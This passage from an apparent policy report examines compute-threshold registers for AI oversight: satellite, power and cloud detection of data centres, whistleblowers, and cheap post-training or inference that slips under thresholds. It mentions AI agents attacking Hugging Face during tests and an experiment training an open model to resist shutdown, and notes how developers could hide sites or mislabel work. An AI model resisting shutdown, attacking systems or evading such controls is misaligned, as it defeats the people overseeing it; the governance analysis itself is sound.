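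| Chips at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | What an image would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | Large cooling equipment, rare on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | Nothing unusual; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

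Satellite images would therefore work reasonably well for enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a site too small to recognise would need most of a year or longer to reach it. They would be less reliable at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. They would be little use for enforcing a ban at 10²⁴, like the one proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because 100 chips in a container could reach that total within ten months.

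The estimate of what satellites can detect depends on a single study, in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

Electricity records can reveal a building that uses a lot of power day and night. Most offices and shops use less after closing time, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use a lot around the clock. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study measures how often the method raises a false alarm.

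Suppose the false-alarm rate were 5 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of at most 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which would mean up to about 66 false alarms. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW is as many as 30,000, which would mean up to 1,500 false alarms, before counting any other buildings. Officials could inspect 66 sites but would struggle to inspect 1,500. They would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a foreign government might refuse.

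Cloud companies have more precise information in their billing records, which Ansari considers usable now. Software that analyzes power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to warn officials when a customer reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without inspecting the customer's data.

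At the assumed speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A customer using 10,000 chips would reach half of that in:

3.5 million ÷ 10,000 = 350 hours ≈ 15 days

Officials would have about two weeks left to act. But the warning would not cover chips the customer rented elsewhere, or developers with their own data centres.

*Whistleblowers* can explain what a building is used for, which is hard to learn from electricity records. Baker and colleagues think governments could set up programmes to receive their reports and protect them without waiting for new technology. They are unsure how well these programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. About 60 people outside He Jiankui's team knew or suspected what he was doing, but none is known to have alerted a regulator. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could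 come forward.

Baker and colleagues propose combining whistleblower reports with interviews, national intelligence and three technical systems that monitor chips or their connections. They believe governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The technical systems still need substantial development, so for now the evidence would come mainly from people. Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Satellite images and electricity records both become less useful as a site gets smaller, but one employee can report a site of any size.

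All these methods work less well when an owner deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that in that case officials could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Applied to the three cases, the duties would probably have produced these results:

| Case | Would an authority have known in time? | Could it have stopped the work? | Most useful duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes, if OpenAI had to report its early warnings within 72 hours | Yes, if it could keep the tests closed after 5 July | Stop testing and report, with outside approval to restart |
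| OpenAI uses a long-horizon model internally | It would have known of the model, but not of its failures without reports during use | Only with a power to suspend internal use | Notice before internal use, followed by incident reports |
| DeepSeek allegedly trains on restricted chips | Probably not from a register of developers; perhaps from missing chips or an informant | It could have cut off a known supplier, but probably not the training in China | Registration of chips, with inspections |

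## Registering an experiment compared with registering a large project

A register of experiments, such as one listing every project that alters a pathogen, would contain thousands of small plans that often change. A register of large projects, such as the biggest AI training runs, would contain only a few expensive projects, so officials could check it far more easily. But it would omit dangerous work that people can do on a small scale, and more such work becomes possible as AI gets cheaper to build and adapt.

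### Eight differences

The table compares a laboratory experiment with a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at the chip speed, power use and rent assumed earlier.

| | Laboratory experiment | Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands, even in one field | Tens |
| Cost | Sometimes only inexpensive materials | About $139 million |
| Time to completion | Days to years | About 100 days on 29,000 chips, after long planning |
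| Physical traces | Few outside the laboratory | A site using about 29 MW, with large cooling equipment |
| Outsiders who must take part | Suppliers, and sometimes a clinic | Chip makers, an electricity company and often a cloud company |
| Judging danger beforehand | Often possible from the organism and the method | Difficult until the model exists |
| Changes of plan | Frequent | Few during the main run, many afterwards |
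| Secrets in an entry | An unpublished idea, or a way to make something harmful | The timing of a new model, where it is and how the company protects it |

Large AI projects leave physical traces that let officials check whether a company has left something out of its registration, whereas a laboratory that edits embryos looks like any other laboratory. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, so nobody could have built it unnoticed. Even smuggled chips can show up in trade statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

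A company also has good reason to settle its plans before a large run, because the run ties up so much of its computing power. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Companies therefore test their methods in many smaller runs first. Laboratory scientists, by contrast, change their plans as results come in, which is why British animal licences are amended so often. A register of experiments would soon be out of date unless scientists kept amending their entries.

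Officials can judge the danger of an experiment beforehand more easily than that of a large training run, because the amount of computation planned for a run is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, but the article argues that people often need the answer to be exactly right.

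A leaked entry for a pathogen experiment might give a terrorist part of the method. A leaked one for a training run could reveal to a spy which data centre to attack and when, though it would not let anyone rebuild the model.

### How many large runs there are

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might have reached that level. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative. Developers often keep the totals secret, and Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In September 2026, the largest run Epoch knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

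These numbers support the claim that large runs are few, but a fixed threshold will cover more of them each year. The table combines counts and forecasts from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) with a forecast from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| Threshold | Models above it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 | May 2025 |
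| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 | End of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 30, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 | Start of 2027 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 235, with a plausible range of 61 to 528 | 2030 |

Epoch counts a model and its later variants once, so a register that required an entry for every variant would be longer.

The EU is already facing this problem. The drafters of its code of practice for the largest models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, according to *AI Act Documents*. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were about to pass the 10²⁵ threshold in April 2026, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

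*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) suggests that linking the threshold to the largest current runs may keep the number of runs it covers manageable. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects only about 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth as much computation as that year's largest run. But the largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so to keep pace, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to rise to 5 × 10²⁶ after one year and 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two.

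### Screening 100,000 experiments

Invented numbers show why a short list matters so much. Suppose scientists register 100,000 experiments, of which ten are dangerous. A screen catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

0.9 × 10 = 9 dangerous experiments

0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 harmless experiments

The screen flags about 1,009 experiments, only one in 112 of which is dangerous, and it misses one dangerous experiment. The screen is fairly accurate, but there are so many harmless experiments that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

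If an expert needs ten working days to review each flagged experiment and works 220 days a year, the regulator needs:

1,009 × 10 ÷ 220 ≈ 46 experts

A regulator with 20 training runs to review could examine every one without screening them first. The same 46 experts could together spend about 500 working days on each. They might still misjudge a model, but they would have time to question its developers, visit the data centre and repeat the company's tests.

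The scientists would do even more work than the regulator. If each form took two hours, they would spend 200,000 hours on them, about as much as 114 people working full time for a year.

A narrower rule could help more than a better screen. If it exempted 99 percent of the harmless experiments, about 1,000 would remain, and the screen would flag ten of those along with nine dangerous ones. But it is hard to write a rule that exempts so many harmless experiments and no dangerous ones, and the US list of select agents fails to do so.

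The example also assumes that people register and tell the truth. If the ten dangerous experiments were run by people like He Jiankui, who hid his work from the authorities, the experts would spend the year reviewing about 1,000 harmless projects.

### Who should have to file

A central authority would struggle to make the first check on 100,000 experiments. The investigator knows the plan best but has the most to lose if someone stops it, so the site is a better choice. The Maryland team's survey of pathogen research found an average of about eight affected researchers at each facility. A local committee could question eight people, and the national authority could focus on supervising the committees and reviewing the cases they referred. Suppliers should also check buyers' licences, which might expose someone who never files, such as the owner of the Reedley laboratory.

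The company should register a large training run because it sets the budget and chooses the design. Its suppliers can then confirm the figures. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

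Reports from these suppliers would also cover customers who are not well-known AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

A register of final training runs would leave out most of the research, even at the big developers. Final runs account for a minority of spending on computing for research and development, according to a March 2026 article in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of the rest goes to experiments that may never lead to a product. To cover the dangerous experiments, the law would have to put a duty on the whole company as well as require an entry for each large run.

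### How a developer can need less training

A compute threshold works best when developers can build more capable models only through larger training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that this may be changing for *pretraining*, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. If smaller runs can produce leading models, officials will have more developers to watch and will find them harder to identify, because those developers will no longer need as much computing power. Transformer reported later in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation for pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

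Training the same capability also gets cheaper. If better algorithms halve the necessary computation every nine months, the estimate cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, then a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to the EU's 10²⁵ threshold after:

log₂(10) × 9 ≈ 30 months

People may not have to wait that long to get a similar model. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model with downloadable weights was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

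Developers can also improve results after training by using more computation for *inference*, the process of running a finished model. The model might reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ with enough inference. The smaller training run would be at a tenth of the EU's threshold. Neither the EU's AI Act nor President Biden's revoked order attached duties to inference.

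*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. That would make the measure more accurate but harder to register. A training run has a planned size and end date, but customers may use the finished model millions of times, with a different amount of computation each time. Officials could monitor inference instead, and Ansari finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control it, though none is adequate against a powerful state that runs the model itself.

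According to the law journal article's figures, other improvements after training, such as *fine-tuning* a model on examples of a particular task, can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 30 times more computation would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Reusing a model that someone else has trained saves still more. *Thomson* (2026), a project that continues the training of existing models, reports using about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for its larger model, less than 5 percent of the EU's threshold. The training took about 88,000 chip-hours, which would cost $440,000 at an assumed $5 an hour for the project's newer chips. In the same project, changing the values of an earlier, smaller model took only 49 chip-hours, which would cost about $250.

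One answer is to set a separate limit for post-training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the international agreement drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The larger Thomson run would exceed this limit if officials counted the whole run as post-training. The 49-hour job would use about a thousandth of the limit.

### The case for a first filter

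Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these weaknesses but reply that officials need a way to choose models before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that tests can reliably establish a model's capabilities only after training. Tests also lack common standards, so two evaluators can disagree about the same model, and developers can train models to game the tests. The article recommends using compute to choose which models to examine, then testing those models.

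Despite his criticisms, Ansari also considers thresholds useful for an initial screen. Large runs may still be necessary to overtake the leaders. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that major improvements have usually required about ten times more training, even when developers could start from an open model. You told Transformer that a 10²⁷ run would need at least 200,000 chips and that he did not expect a new one until 2027. A project of that size would be very hard to hide.

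A register of large runs can therefore give early warning of what smaller developers will be able to do later. If officials found that a new closed model could break into hospital networks, a lag of six to seven months would give hospitals about half a year to improve their defences before anyone could download a similar model. The warning would help even if the later model stayed below every threshold, but not if the dangerous ability first appeared in a small, specialised model.

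Keeping the threshold up to date is difficult because officials have reasons to move it in opposite directions. The growing number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is a reason to raise it, and Ansari's study of hardware controls cites a recommendation to move the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Some researchers would adjust the measure for algorithmic progress, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but they have not agreed on how to calculate the adjustment.

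Setting two thresholds would ease the conflict. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 proposal described in the law journal article, would have required developers of smaller models to register in advance and run standard tests, and developers of larger ones to have a safety plan and a permit. If the registration form were short, the lower threshold could cover many models with little work, leaving the regulator's experts free to examine the largest.

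### A small model for biology or chemistry

MegaSyn, a drug-design program, shows that a dangerous result may need little computation. Researchers told it to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands, including known biochemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but MegaSyn designs chemicals, so that threshold would not have applied however much computation its training used.

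A biological model could also be far below the threshold. At the chip speed assumed earlier, training one with 10²¹ FLOP would take about 700 chip-hours. Eight chips could finish in under four days, for about $1,400 at $2 per chip-hour.

The government could lower the biological threshold to 10²¹, but it would have to decide which models counted as biological. The law journal article warns that officials may find it hard to verify how much biological data a developer used. A developer could also add enough ordinary text to keep biological data below half of the total. Applying the 10²¹ threshold to every model instead would cover the 324 models Epoch had already found above 10²³, along with many smaller ones.

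Registering the model would still not reveal how people used it. MegaSyn became dangerous without a new training run, when its users changed what they asked for. A duty to register each use would cover much of biology. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints, papers released before journal review, acknowledged using a language model. A slightly higher share acknowledged using specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

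A compute register is therefore a poor fit for these models. Review makes more sense when someone wants to turn a design into a substance or an organism, as the 2026 US policy on pathogen research does for viruses. By then, reviewers have a specific organism and method to judge, and the scientist needs a laboratory and materials. Suppliers would still have to check customers the policy doesn't cover, such as laboratories without federal funding.

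### A dangerous AI experiment on eight chips

Now imagine a researcher who downloads a capable open model and spends two days training it to avoid being shut down. With eight chips at the assumed speed, the experiment would use:

8 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 172,800 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about one part in 18,000 of the EU's threshold, and the chips would cost less than $800 to rent. A threshold low enough to cover this experiment would also cover a great deal of ordinary work. The world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips could form about 2.5 million groups of eight, which could run roughly 460 million two-day jobs a year. If only one in a thousand of those jobs required registration, the authority would receive 460,000 forms a year.

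With the same error rate and review time as in the screening example, officials would get about 4,600 false alarms and need about 210 experts. If each expert cost $150,000 a year, the total would be about $31 million. Researchers would spend 920,000 hours filling in the forms, equal to about 520 full-time jobs.

A rich government could afford the experts, but it would have more trouble finding that many, and designing a screen that worked would be harder still. The error rates are invented, and a short form might not separate dangerous AI experiments from harmless ones nearly as well as those rates imply. The researcher could also describe the project as routine fine-tuning, or not file the form at all.

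A cheaper rule would follow the Maryland plan for pathogens and require registration based on an experiment's method. Companies with the most capable models would have to register experiments that train a model to resist control or copy itself, or that remove its safeguards and give it a possible route to the internet. If five companies each registered 200 such experiments a year, the authority would have 1,000 to review, about as many as the screen flagged among 100,000. It could examine all of them with about 45 experts and compare the registrations with the companies' computer logs.

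That rule would cover experiments on the newest models, which outsiders cannot download, but not the researcher with eight chips. A register of chips probably wouldn't cover that researcher either, since even the strict draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would exempt a cluster that small.
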